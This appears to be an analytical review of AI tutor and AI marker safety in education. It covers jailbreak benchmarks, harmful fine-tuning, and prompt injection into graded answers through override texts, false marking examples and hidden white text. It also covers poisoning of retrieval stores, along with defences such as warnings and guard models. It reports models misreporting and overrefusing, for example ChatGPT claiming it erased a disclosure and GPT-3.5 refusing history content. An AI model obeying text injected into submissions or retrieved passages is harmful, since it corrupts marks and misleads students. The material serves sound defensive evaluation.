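*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the attack in the tutor's instructions. Each of its 801 prompts pairs a student's request with a teacher persona whose mistaken belief justifies granting it. A mild example would be a teacher who believes deadlines are cruel and therefore writes students' essays for them.

Of these prompts, 676 cover four areas: self-harm and hate speech, health and drugs, illegal uses of technology, and political misinformation. For each area, the team combined 13 personas with 13 requests. The 676 prompts therefore contain only 52 different requests, so a few unusual ones could affect the results a lot. The other 125 prompts cover academic misconduct, including ghostwriting, invented data and cheating during an exam.

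Fourteen models replied once to each prompt. DeepSeek-V3 then judged, by majority of nine votes, whether each reply gave real help with the harmful request. The team chose it because it agreed most closely with human labels on a sample of 200 replies (κ = 0.88). DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the models tested, but there is no obvious sign of bias towards its own replies, since these had the highest attack success rate. The table shows six of the fourteen models.

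| Model | Attack success | Refused and explained the harm | Refused without explaining | Weak refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 14.5% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 79.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (with reasoning) | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| EduChat-R1 | 70.0% | 28.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 41.9% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.0% | 64.5% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

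All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. EduChat-R1, an education model, did about as badly as the general models of its size, so a school shouldn't treat an education label as evidence of safety.

Jiang and colleagues found that the safest models most often refused with an explanation of why the request was harmful (r = −0.77 between attack success and explained refusals). Much of this correlation is arithmetic. The four outcomes add up to about 100% and the other kinds of refusal are rare, so a model that complies less often will almost always have more explained refusals. A good explanation is useful to a student, but it isn't evidence that the tutor is hard to attack. GLM-Z1-9B explained every one of its refusals, compared with 89% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it complied with harmful requests almost three times as often.

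Students normally can't write a tutor's system prompt, so these rates don't measure how often a student typing into the chat would succeed. They are more relevant to a school where someone has stolen a staff login, or to a website where anyone can build a tutor and share it with a class.

The benchmark also has 2,636 multiple-choice questions that involve no attack. In each, the model must pick every good reply to a student from a list that also contains incompetent, offensive and lazy ones. The models did worst on emotional support, choosing at least one bad reply in 44.7% of those questions on average. For every model, more than half of the errors in this category were lazy replies, while 8% to 19% were offensive. A tutor built on one of these models may be more likely to give an upset student a lazy reply than an offensive one, although these questions test how models choose replies, not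 how they write them.

### How fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour

A supplier may fine-tune a model on examples of good teaching. Training changes the model's parameters, θ, to make the example replies, *y*, more probable given the requests, *x*:

θ* = arg min E[−log P_θ(*y* | *x*)]

Nothing in this formula preserves the refusals the model learned earlier. If some examples show a helpful reply to a harmful request, training makes the model more likely to help with other harmful requests. Such examples could come from poisoned data or unchecked chat logs.

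In *Unified defense for large language models against jailbreak and fine-tuning attacks*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can be led into harmful content in education. They built EduHarm, a set of harmful requests from teaching, learning, administration, assessment and research, each paired with a harmless request that has the same educational purpose. They then fine-tuned three small models on 1,000 examples of an ordinary task, such as sorting news stories. In the attack, 100 of the 1,000 examples were harmful.

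| Model | Attack success, no harmful examples | 10% harmful examples | 10% harmful, with the team's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 98% | 15% |
| InnoSpark-7B (an education model) | 37% | 97% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 42% | 15% |

A hundred examples were enough to remove nearly all refusals from two of the models. Qwen3-8B resisted much better on the news story task, but its rate reached 89% when the ordinary examples were math word problems and, apparently, 20% of the data was harmful. Its result on news stories therefore offers little reassurance to developers of mathematics tutors.

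The fine-tuned models still did their ordinary task well. Llama-3.2-3B sorted 88% of news stories correctly when fine-tuned without the harmful examples and 90% when fine-tuned with them. A supplier that checks only whether fine-tuning improved the tutor's teaching could miss the damage, so suppliers should repeat their safety tests after every round of training.

### A defence inside the model, and its cost

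Yi and colleagues base their defence on earlier research that separates two signals in a model's internal activity. One reflects whether the model treats the request as harmful, and it is clearest at the end of the user's message. The other reflects whether the model will refuse, and it is clearest at the end of the whole input, just before the reply. To measure them, the team compared the model's internal state, *h*, with its average state for harmful requests that it refused, *C*ᵣ, and for harmless requests that it accepted, *C*ₐ:

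*s* = cos(*h*, *C*ᵣ) − cos(*h*, *C*ₐ)

A positive *s* means the state is closer to the refused requests. Fine-tuning mostly weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. Some jailbreaks also weakened the harmfulness signal, perhaps because a long story draws the model's attention away from the dangerous words.

The defence therefore uses the harmfulness signal, in three steps:

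1. It finds the tokens that most raise the probability of an agreeable opening to the reply, and reduces their influence.
2. Small classifiers at several layers of the model estimate from the harmfulness signal whether the request is unsafe, and the defence combines their scores.
3. If the combined score passes a threshold, the message goes through an altered layer that the team trained to refuse. Otherwise it takes the normal path.

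This defence cut average attack success on Qwen3-8B from 76% to 11% across eight jailbreaks and the plain requests. On InnoSpark-7B, the average fell only from 78% to 36%. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the paper's text claims that the defence completely stopped two of the strongest jailbreaks on Qwen3-8B, but its results show them succeeding 36% and 14% of the time. The paper also gives identical attack success rates under the defence for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, to two decimal places, at both levels of harmful fine-tuning data, which may be a copying error.

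The team measured wrongful refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Qwen3-8B answered 99.6% of them without the defence and 93.7% with it, so wrongful refusals rose from about one in 250 to one in 16. The rate on ordinary homework should be lower, because XSTest's questions are meant to be confusing. The defence also lowered the model's score on a test of conversation from 7.53 to 6.95 and made the three models take 41% to 54% longer to generate each token.

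The defence also needs access to the model's parameters. A school that uses a model through another company's servers can't install the defence and would have to ask the supplier to do it.

### What happens in a released product

All the tests above except the one on ChatGPT used models without a product's age settings, buttons and alerts. *ChatGPT for Teens* reports a test of the whole product by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched protections that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to teenagers. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September, about half before the launch and half after.

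Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18, but found that ChatGPT generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and that it refused sexual role play. The most serious failures were in getting help to a teenager in crisis.

Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource in 77% of its replies to those prompts before the launch and 74% after. The difference is about six prompts and could be due to chance. Replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while replies encouraging the teenager to speak to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Because the two rounds took place at different times, a change in the underlying model could also explain the differences.

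These results fit an earlier test by Common Sense Media (2025), which found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but still missed other mental health conditions.

### Missed alerts and OpenAI's objection

Parents who link their account to their child's can get an alert when OpenAI's systems flag a dangerous conversation. Testers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. None of the accounts produced an alert.

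OpenAI told Marketplace that most of this testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the company also suggested a technical issue may have delayed messages. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but did not give a number. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that, before testing, Common Sense Media had also checked with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched.

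OpenAI's objection is serious for this test because an account linked minutes earlier couldn't have produced an alert, whatever the tester wrote. It also weakens Common Sense Media's preferred explanation, that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations. The accounts that did produce alerts had been in use for weeks, so they had both longer histories and more time for the link to become active.

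But the objection doesn't explain the results on those older accounts. Before the launch, one linked account received 541 prompts that called for a crisis resource. It produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. After the launch, another account received 251 such prompts and produced two alerts, both within an hour. Three days is far too slow, although the small number of alerts doesn't mean the system missed hundreds of crises, since one alert can cover many messages.

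KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

A school's tutor would more likely alert staff than parents. To test the alerts, the school should finish setting up the accounts, wait out any activation delay, send a scripted disclosure and record when a staff member receives the alert. The school should also register students' ages itself, because the tutor may not infer them from what students write. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds wrote about middle school and gave their age as 13, but about 1,000 prompts over seven days never triggered the teen protections.

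### Getting around study mode

ChatGPT's study mode is supposed to guide students with hints instead of answers. Common Sense Media gave it 40 homework assignments on each of two accounts and found several ways around it, none of which required a jailbreak.

The simplest way for a student to get an answer is to press a button. After the launch, when a student asked ChatGPT to do an assignment, it often displayed options that included "Show me the answer". These options appeared in 43% of replies to a 13-year-old's account during study hours set by a parent, and in 90% of replies to a 17-year-old's account. OpenAI says they give teenagers agency over how they learn.

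The study hours depend on a label that ChatGPT puts at the start of the student's message. The student can delete this label, and in tests ChatGPT then completed every assignment. With study mode off, a reminder suggesting study mode appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them.

A leakage test of the underlying model would miss all of this, because the student doesn't have to persuade the model. A tester has to try the buttons and settings as well as the chat. Common Sense Media also asks, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published before testing, whether a stuck student could get the answer in another mode or while logged out. If a school wants study mode to be compulsory, the application has to enforce it on the server, where students can't edit it.

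Common Sense Media's *Khanmigo* reviews the tutor that Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, runs on OpenAI's models. The review credits Khan Academy with limiting conversations to activities that the nonprofit is more confident will work as intended. It criticises simulated conversations with historical figures, which are speculation but feel authentic, and warns that students who trust Khan Academy may not check what Khanmigo tells them. The review gives no attack success rates, so it can't show whether Khanmigo is harder to lead into harmful content than ChatGPT. Limiting the activities should give users fewer chances to claim a false classroom purpose, but a tester should try the historical figures because they give the model a persona.

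### Scoring the replies

A tutor can refuse in its first sentence and give the harmful content in its second. ChatGPT for Teens did something similar when it declined a violent role play and then continued the scene. The *EduGuardBench* scoring guide rightly counts replies that refuse and then comply as harmful.

The guide is too lenient about weak refusals, such as replies that suggest a rewording that might work or give borderline information that still helps. It calls these the worst kind of refusal but doesn't count them in the attack success rate. Counting them would raise GPT-4o's rate from 42.8% to 51.2%. Testers should count any reply that contains usable help as a failure, and report partial compliance separately so that others can see how much it adds to the rate.

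To measure excessive refusal, the test needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, like the pairs in EduHarm. The tutor should pass a pair only if it refuses the harmful request and helps with the harmless one. Charles and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 refusing to show examples of people affected by slavery, citing its content policy. A history tutor that did this would fail to help students even when no one was attacking it, and they might conclude that the subject was forbidden.

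Testers should score referrals separately, because an attack test counts a polite refusal as a success even when the student has just said she wants to hurt herself. Clinicians should decide in advance which messages call for a referral and which don't. Unnecessary referrals matter because students who see too many may stop reading them. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't need one.

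| What the tutor does | Harmful content | Legitimate help | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, then supplies the content | Fail | Not tested | Not tested |
| Refuses, but gives usable hints | Fail (partial) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Refuses a harmless question on a sensitive topic | Pass | Fail | Not tested |
| Refuses a distressed student's harmful request and suggests no one who can help | Pass | Not tested | Fail |
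| Answers a routine question about ADHD and adds a crisis hotline | Pass | Pass | Fail (unnecessary) |

The test should also continue after a disclosure. One tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended speaking to an adult. A frightened student might well take back what she said, so a school's tutor should still keep the record and alert staff.

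## Testing whether submitted work can change its own mark

A student who wants an answer from a tutor can adjust each message after a refusal. When the tutor marks work, the student usually gets one submission and sees only the mark. But the model has to read the submission, so the student can include something addressed to the model.

An automatic marker builds one prompt for each answer. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested one at Michigan State University in *Important** You should give me full credits!*. Its prompt tells the model to mark as an expert instructor, then gives the question, the student's answer, a reference answer and the scoring rubric. The model reasons about the answer and returns a score. Teachers can write the rubric in plain language and the model will follow it. This is convenient, but it also means that if a student ends a geography essay with a new rubric,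 the model may follow that one instead.

Marking programs were easy to fool before they used language models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GradingAttack*, recount that students got credit from older programs by submitting disorganised keywords, and that researchers did so with random characters and shuffled words. These tricks worked because the programs judged answers by crude measures. A language model can usually recognise such answers as nonsense, but it can also follow instructions written into an answer.

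### One text for every question

The Michigan State team used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student responses to each. Most questions were worth three or four marks. Five models marked the responses: GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The attacker is a student who doesn't know which model marks the work, what its prompt says or what is in the rubric. He sees only final scores. He also has to add the same text to every answer, because in an exam he wouldn't know the questions in advance. If *f* is the marker, *q* a question, *a* an answer and *r* the rubric, he wants the text *x* that makes this sum as large as possible:

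Σ [*f*(*q*, *a* + *x*, *r*) − *f*(*q*, *a*, *r*)]

The team tried three ways of finding such a text. The first was to write five by hand, as a student might. One claims that the rubric has changed, one claims that any answer is now correct, and one replaces the question with a trivial sum and answers that. Of the other two, one orders the marker to give full marks and one assigns it the role of a lenient teacher.

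The second way was automatic refinement. An attacking model with weakened safety training wrote a text, the team added it to practice answers, and Gemini 3 Flash marked them. The attacking model was then given the scores and tried again, and the team kept the text that raised marks the most. The practice questions were separate from the 30 in the test.

The third way uses false marking examples instead of an order to the marker. The team put 32 of them before the student's real answer, each with a question, an answer and a high mark. In one, the comment praises a blank answer for its technical details. Many real markers include a few marked examples in the prompt to show the model the standard, and a model that learns from genuine examples can learn from false ones too.

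### How often marks rose, and by how much

The team's success rate is the share of attacked answers that got a higher mark, by any amount, than the same answers did without the attack. The average gain is the mean change in mark as a fraction of the question's maximum, so that questions with different maximums can be compared.

The average success rate across the models, attacks and subjects was 56.9%. False examples worked best overall. Refinement was weaker and less consistent than writing the text by hand, which the team attributes to the feedback. A refusal in a chat gives the attacker some idea of what went wrong, but a score of 1 out of 3 does not.

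Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model. Both the hand-written and the refined texts raised its marks less than 10% of the time in every subject. The false examples worked much more often, raising 40% of its marks even when the prompt included a warning. As in the leakage tests, testing only direct orders would have made the model look safer than it was.

The average gain is easier to judge in marks. With a warning in the prompt, the hand-written texts gave an average gain of 0.32 on Gemini 3 Flash. On a 20-mark question, that would be

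0.32 × 20 = 6.4 marks

Only 56% of the answers gained marks, so those that did must have gained at least 11 each on average. This assumes the effect scales up from three- and four-mark questions, which the team didn't test. On the same scale, the false examples added an average of 2.4 marks on Claude.

### What GradingAttack measured

*GradingAttack*, published earlier in 2026, tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that marked answers as right or wrong. Its role-play attack told the model to pretend that an answer was correct. The average success rate ranged from 38% to 49% across the five sets of questions, but the attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at least 98% of the time on every set. A second attack used an automated search to find 20 tokens that pushed the model towards the mark the attacker wanted. It succeeded 15% to 28% of the time.

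The Michigan State paper objects that *GradingAttack* measures success only by the fall in marking accuracy, whereas a student wants a higher mark. The general point is right. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers deserve to pass, and that a strict marker passes 50 of those and fails the rest, so it marks 80 answers correctly. If an attack makes it pass every answer, accuracy falls only from 80% to 70%, even though half the answers now get a higher mark.

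As a description of *GradingAttack*, though, the objection isn't quite fair. The paper reports how often the marker gave the mark the attacker wanted, and its stated aim was to change marks while leaving overall accuracy almost the same, so that nobody would notice. It combines the two in a camouflage score. With the settings the paper uses, this is

score = √*s* / (π√(*x*(1 − *x*)))

where *s* is the success rate and *x* is accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it, capped at 0.99. The formula has an odd property. For a given success rate, the score is lowest when accuracy halves, and it is just as high when accuracy falls to 1% of its old level as when it stays at 99%. An attack that wrecked the marker completely would therefore count as well hidden.

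The paper also reports that the attack was easier to hide when it caused some right answers to be marked wrong, to balance the wrong answers marked right. This would make sense for someone who controlled a whole class's submissions, but not for a single student, who has no reason to lower his own mark.

A bigger problem for applying these results to schools is that *GradingAttack* added the attack text to the end of the whole marking prompt, while a student can write only in the answer space. In a test on a set of Chinese college entrance questions, the role-play text succeeded 49% of the time at the end of the prompt and 30% directly after the student's answer. The main results therefore probably overstate what a student could do. The computer search is also beyond most students because it needs access to the model's internals.

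### Separating the attack from ordinary variation

A language model may give the same answer a 2 one day and a 3 the next. If any rise in the mark counts as a success, this variation will make some attacks seem to work when they had no effect.

Suppose a marker gives an answer the same mark again 80% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to go up or down. An attack with no effect would then appear to succeed 10% of the time. The Michigan State team ran the models at their default settings, which allow some randomness, and marked each answer five times to reduce its effect. But the paper doesn't compare two sets of marks given without an attack, so we can't tell how much of the 56.9% would have happened anyway.

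The problem is visible in one case, where the prompt included a warning and the refined text "succeeded" on 20% of answers marked by Llama-3.1-8B but lowered the average mark by 5% of the scale. The average gain is a safer measure because random rises and falls mostly cancel out, and by that measure the strongest attacks clearly worked.

*GradingAttack* mostly avoided random variation in the models' replies by turning their randomness off. But adding any sentence to a prompt, even an irrelevant one about the weather, can still change the reply slightly.

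Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *This is an Excellent Paper*. They had models give marks out of 10 to 72 student papers and 72 longer professional papers. Each model marked every paper ten times with nothing added and ten times in each of six attack conditions, for a total of about 40,000 markings. The attacks were a single sentence or a long paragraph demanding full marks, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. The difference between the average marks with and without an attack is a reasonable estimate of its effect.

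On Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the attacks raised marks by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of 10. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, raising marks by more than 10 points when the attack text came at the beginning or middle of the longer papers. Marks from the smaller GPT-4o mini rose by nearly 20 points on average.

These results don't really conflict with Michigan State's, though they look much more reassuring. Wanjura and colleagues tested only simple orders, and their models were larger, apart from GPT-4o mini. Claude resisted simple orders in both studies. Nobody tried false examples, the most effective attack, on Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, so their resistance to it is unknown.

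Some effects are too large to be explained by variation in marking, even when each essay isn't marked repeatedly. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, added one sentence to the end of 100 Estonian ninth-grade essays and had GPT-4.1 mark them. Every mark rose, by between 2 and 16 points out of 27, with an average rise of 6.43. If the sentence had no effect, some marks would have fallen. The marking prompt had no protection against such additions, and because GPT-4.1 marked nine criteria separately, it received the sentence nine times for each essay.

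Comparing an attacked mark with a human's mark can also make general leniency look like a successful attack. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) tested six models on about 25,000 altered programming assignments, all based on incorrect solutions. They counted an attack as successful only if the mark was more than 15% higher than the work deserved under the rubric. This is stricter than counting any rise, but a model that is generous to everyone could pass that threshold without an attack.

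Their results also show why averages over many attacks can mislead, since a student needs only one technique that works. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about 5 extra marks out of 100 on average across all the techniques, but about 65 extra for role play alone.

A school can measure ordinary variation by marking the same 100 answers twice with nothing added, then once with a harmless sentence about as long as the attack. It can then mark them with the attack and compare the results. The persuasion experiments used harmless control messages for the same reason. If 12% of marks rise with the harmless sentence and 15% with the attack, there isn't much to worry about.

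### Warnings in the marking prompt

The cheapest defence is to tell the marker not to obey anything in the student's answer. The Michigan State team wrote three warnings and put each in a different place:

- Before the answer, a warning says that everything between two markers is the student's text and that any instructions inside it don't count.
- Directly after the answer, another lists common tricks, such as invented rubrics and changes of role, and tells the model to ignore them.
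- At the end of the prompt, after the rubric, a third says that only the official rubric is valid.

A fourth version combined all three.

Warnings changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1% of the scale on average. They also reduced the success rate of the hand-written texts and the false examples, but it stayed above 30% for most of the models. Llama-3.1-8B raised the marks of all answers that contained a hand-written text when it was given no warning, and still raised 95% of them with one.

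To find out where a warning works best, the team measured Qwen3-4B's attention, which is roughly how much the model draws on each part of its input as it writes. A warning before the answer cut attention to the attack text by 54.5%, compared with about 28% for a warning after the answer and about 32% for one at the end. The team's explanation is that the first warning affects how the model reads the answer, while the later ones have to counteract an instruction the model has already processed.

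That is plausible, but the three warnings differ in wording as well as position. A proper test would put the same warning in all three places. The comparison also covers only one small model and one kind of attack, and it measures attention rather than the final mark. Still, putting the warning first takes no extra work, so there is little reason not to.

### Guard models, and why false examples got past them

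A guard model can read each submission before the marker does and hold back anything that looks like an attack. PIGuard, which was built to detect prompt injection, did best in the Michigan State test. OSS-Guard, which checks text against a written policy, came second. The table shows the share of attacks each one caught.

| Attack | PIGuard | OSS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 94% | 96% |
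| Automatically refined | 88% | 7% |
| False examples | 78% | 3% |

Guard models are trained mostly on attacks that contain commands, such as to ignore instructions or take on a new role. The hand-written texts contain such commands, but each false example has none and looks like ordinary marking material. The harm comes from having 32 of them in a row, which a guard trained to detect suspicious commands will tend to miss.

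Detection rates also varied between subjects. With GPT-5 mini as the marker, PIGuard caught every hand-written attack in the science and artificial intelligence answers but only 75% of those in essays. It caught 96% of the false examples in chemistry and 51% in earth science. OSS-Guard's results also depended heavily on the wording of its policy. On the artificial intelligence questions, a second version of the policy raised the detection rate for refined attacks from 4% to 28% but lowered the rate for hand-written attacks from 100% to 6%.

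The next table compares a warning with PIGuard by how often marks still rose.

| Marker | Hand-written, warning | Hand-written, PIGuard | False examples, warning | False examples, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

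PIGuard did better in every case, but the comparison overstates its advantage because the team assumed that each answer PIGuard caught would get the mark it would have had without the attack. In practice, someone has to remove the added text and mark the answer again, or mark it by hand.

PIGuard wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers in the tests with hand-written and refined texts. If 1% of 10,000 submissions contained an attack, it would flag about 94 real attacks and 40 honest answers. Those 40 could easily include a computer science essay that quotes a prompt injection in order to discuss it. Because a false alarm can lead to an accusation of cheating, a flag should send the work to a person rather than automatically lower the mark.

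The team also checked the marker's reasoning after it had marked. In successful attacks, the marker often wrote that it was following an updated instruction. Searching for such statements is easy, but it probably won't work reliably elsewhere. In Wanjura and colleagues' trials, the larger models mentioned the added text only 1.4% of the time, and GPT-4o mini, which was much easier to manipulate, never mentioned it.

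Another idea is to mark the same answer several times and pass it to a teacher if the marks differ. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) proposes this as a safeguard against claims the model invents. It would help less against an attack that works every time, because each attempt would give the same wrong mark.

Limiting the length of answers might do more against false examples than any of these measures. Thirty-two examples take up a lot of space, and a three-mark question doesn't need an answer several pages long. The Michigan State team didn't test a length limit, and it would be less useful for essays.

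### Code that carries instructions

Programming assignments give students more places to hide an instruction. *The Compliance Paradox* (2026) tested nine models on submissions in Python, C, C++ and Java, with instructions hidden in parts of the code that the compiler ignores. The instructions don't change how the program runs, so running it won't reveal them.

Running the submitted code gives a result that the student can't argue with. In Sahoo and colleagues' rubric, 60 of the 100 marks were for correct behaviour on general and unusual cases, and ordinary test programs can award those marks without a language model. A comment claiming that all the tests passed, one of the tricks in the study, would then affect at most the remaining 40 marks. Removing comments before the model reads the code would help with those, although a student can also put words into variable names.

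### Hidden text in submitted work

A student who adds an instruction in plain view risks a teacher reading it. *When AI Is Fooled* (Milani, Franzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an easy way to avoid this, in which the student makes the instruction white or extremely small and the teacher gives the file to a chatbot to mark.

The team tested such instructions using 32 real exam answers from a business course at Hong Kong Baptist University, marked out of 12. They used the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot available in August 2025. The team asked for either a pass or a mark in the top quarter of the scale. When the chatbots marked answers one at a time, every attack reached its target. Asking for a pass raised marks by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the chatbot, and asking for a top-quarter mark raised them by 3.8 to 5.6.

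The gains for a pass may be slightly too high. For that test, the team chose answers that had failed in the first round, and answers picked for their low marks tend to score a little better the second time anyway. This effect is too small to explain gains of four or five marks.

The instructions worked less well when the teacher uploaded the whole group's answers together. Attacks aimed at a top mark then succeeded between 9% and 63% of the time, and average gains fell to between 0.4 and 2.0 marks. This doesn't justify marking in batches, because the chatbots were more lenient with everyone in a batch, some repeated the same comments for different students, and one student's hidden text was in the same input as everyone else's work.

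Sometimes the comment revealed the attack because it contradicted the mark. DeepSeek gave 9 out of 12 to one answer whose analysis it called "critically underdeveloped". A teacher who copied the marks into a gradebook without reading the comments would miss this.

People have used hidden text outside experiments. Wanjura and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in their manuscripts to get favourable peer reviews from AI systems. Those cases involved academics, so they don't show how common the practice is in schools. That would be hard to find out, since the text is meant to be invisible and the models' output rarely refers to it.

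Hidden text is easier to deal with than most attacks on a tutor. The application can strip all formatting from a file and show the teacher the text the model will read, so that white text turns black and tiny text becomes normal size. It could also compare the extracted text with what is visible on the page and flag any difference. Neither check stops an instruction left in plain view, but a teacher who reads the work can find it.

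### Using a person as the second marker

Karjus and colleagues suggest replacing one of two human markers with a model and having a moderator settle large disagreements. Whether this would catch an attack depends on what counts as large. In Estonia's final-year exam, an essay gets a third marker if the first two differ by more than 30%. If that means 30% of the full scale, the threshold is 8.1 marks out of 27.

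In the ninth-grade trial, GPT-4.1 scored essays an average of 1.7 marks higher than the human markers did, before any attack. The 6.4 marks from the attack would widen that gap to 8.1, right on the threshold. Many of the attacked essays would presumably have a gap below the threshold, and since the final mark is the average of the human and AI marks, those students would keep about half of what they gained. A student who asked for a modest rise instead of full marks would be even harder to catch.

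A lower threshold would catch more attacks but send more honest essays to a third marker. The school could instead have a person mark a random sample of essays without seeing the model's scores, and look closely at any that the model rated much higher. Sampling would miss most individual cheats, but it would show whether the model was marking too generously, and students wouldn't know in advance whose work a person would read.

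## Protecting course materials and connected accounts

A student who hides an instruction in an essay can change one mark, but if he hides it in shared class notes that the tutor retrieves from, he can change the answers the tutor gives everyone else.

### What a tutor reads

Most tutors read far more than the chat. The table lists the usual sources and who can write to each.

| Source | Who can normally write to it |
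|---|---|
| Textbooks | The publisher |
| Teacher uploads and course pages | Staff, and anyone with a staff login |
| Forum posts | Students and staff |
| Shared files | Anyone with editing rights |
| Web pages | Their owners; on a wiki, almost anyone |
| User feedback, if the operator adds it to the store or trains on it | Students |

*Battling Botpoop using GenAI for Higher Education* (Thway, Recatala-Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes Professor Leodar, a course chatbot at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. It retrieved material from lecture notes, programming notebooks and textbooks, and its developers added homework exercises and solutions each week. The Ask ME assistant in *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025) takes course content directly from Canvas, a learning management system, which is the software where a school keeps its course pages, messages and marks. Both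 designs keep the tutor up to date, but they could also let false material uploaded from a stolen staff account reach students soon afterwards.

Canvas can also write quiz questions from a PDF a teacher uploads, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Canvas IgniteAI*. If the teacher found the PDF online and it contains a mistake, that mistake could become the official answer.

*Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (Ma, Krone Martins and Lopes, 2024) describes tutors that read text written by students. The system, RAGMan, provided five homework tutors for an introductory course with 455 students at the University of California, Irvine. The tutors retrieved text from project descriptions and from 195 posts on the previous year's course forum. The team removed personal details but kept every post. They acknowledge that some posts may contain wrong answers, though staff had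 usually approved a good answer by the end of a discussion.

RAGMan used a source that students could write to, a forum, but it is not an example of an attack. In a sample of conversations, 98% of replies to questions within the tutors' scope were good, so any wrong posts apparently did little harm in ordinary use. To mislead RAGMan, a student would have had to post a year in advance, probably without knowing that a tutor would later read the forum, although students at a school that already has such a tutor would know.

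### How a planted passage gets into an answer

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for poisoning a retrieval store. The application must retrieve the planted passage, and the passage must lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

To choose passages, the application converts the question *q* and each passage *d* into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then scores each passage by how similar the two lists are:

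score(*q*, *d*) = sim(E(*q*), E(*d*))

The model receives the passages with the highest scores, often the top five. A planted passage mainly has to outscore other passages on the same subject, so a large store gives little protection.

If the model would never give the false answer without the planted passage, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed | retrieved)

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced an attack that plants texts in the store from which a system retrieves passages. Part of each planted text closely matches the target question, which makes the system more likely to retrieve it, and the rest supports a false answer. With five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions. If a system retrieves five passages, all five can be planted texts.

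Later attacks need only one text per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, in which the text describes the correct answer as outdated. In AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), the text covers every part of the question and includes an invented endorsement from an institution, with a recent date. In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the text describes an invented series of events that supposedly changed the answer.

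| Attack | Planted texts per question | Genuine texts in the store | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 2.7 million | 97% |
| AuthChain | 1 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | 78–87% |
| CorruptRAG, as tested by Lu and colleagues | 1 | About 115 to 9,139 | 55–77% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | About 115 to 9,139 | 61–91% |

The AuthChain figures are averages over six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3. The last two rows come from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The CorruptRAG row shows the stronger of its two versions.

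AuthChain's advantage is mostly in the second condition. On web-search questions with GPT-4o, the application retrieved a single PoisonedRAG text 93% of the time and AuthChain's text 91% of the time, but PoisonedRAG's attack succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 84% for AuthChain's. By the formula above, GPT-4o adopted the false answer about 27% of the time when it received the PoisonedRAG text and 92% of the time when it received AuthChain's. These figures may be slightly high, because the researchers counted any reply containing the false answer as a success, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it.

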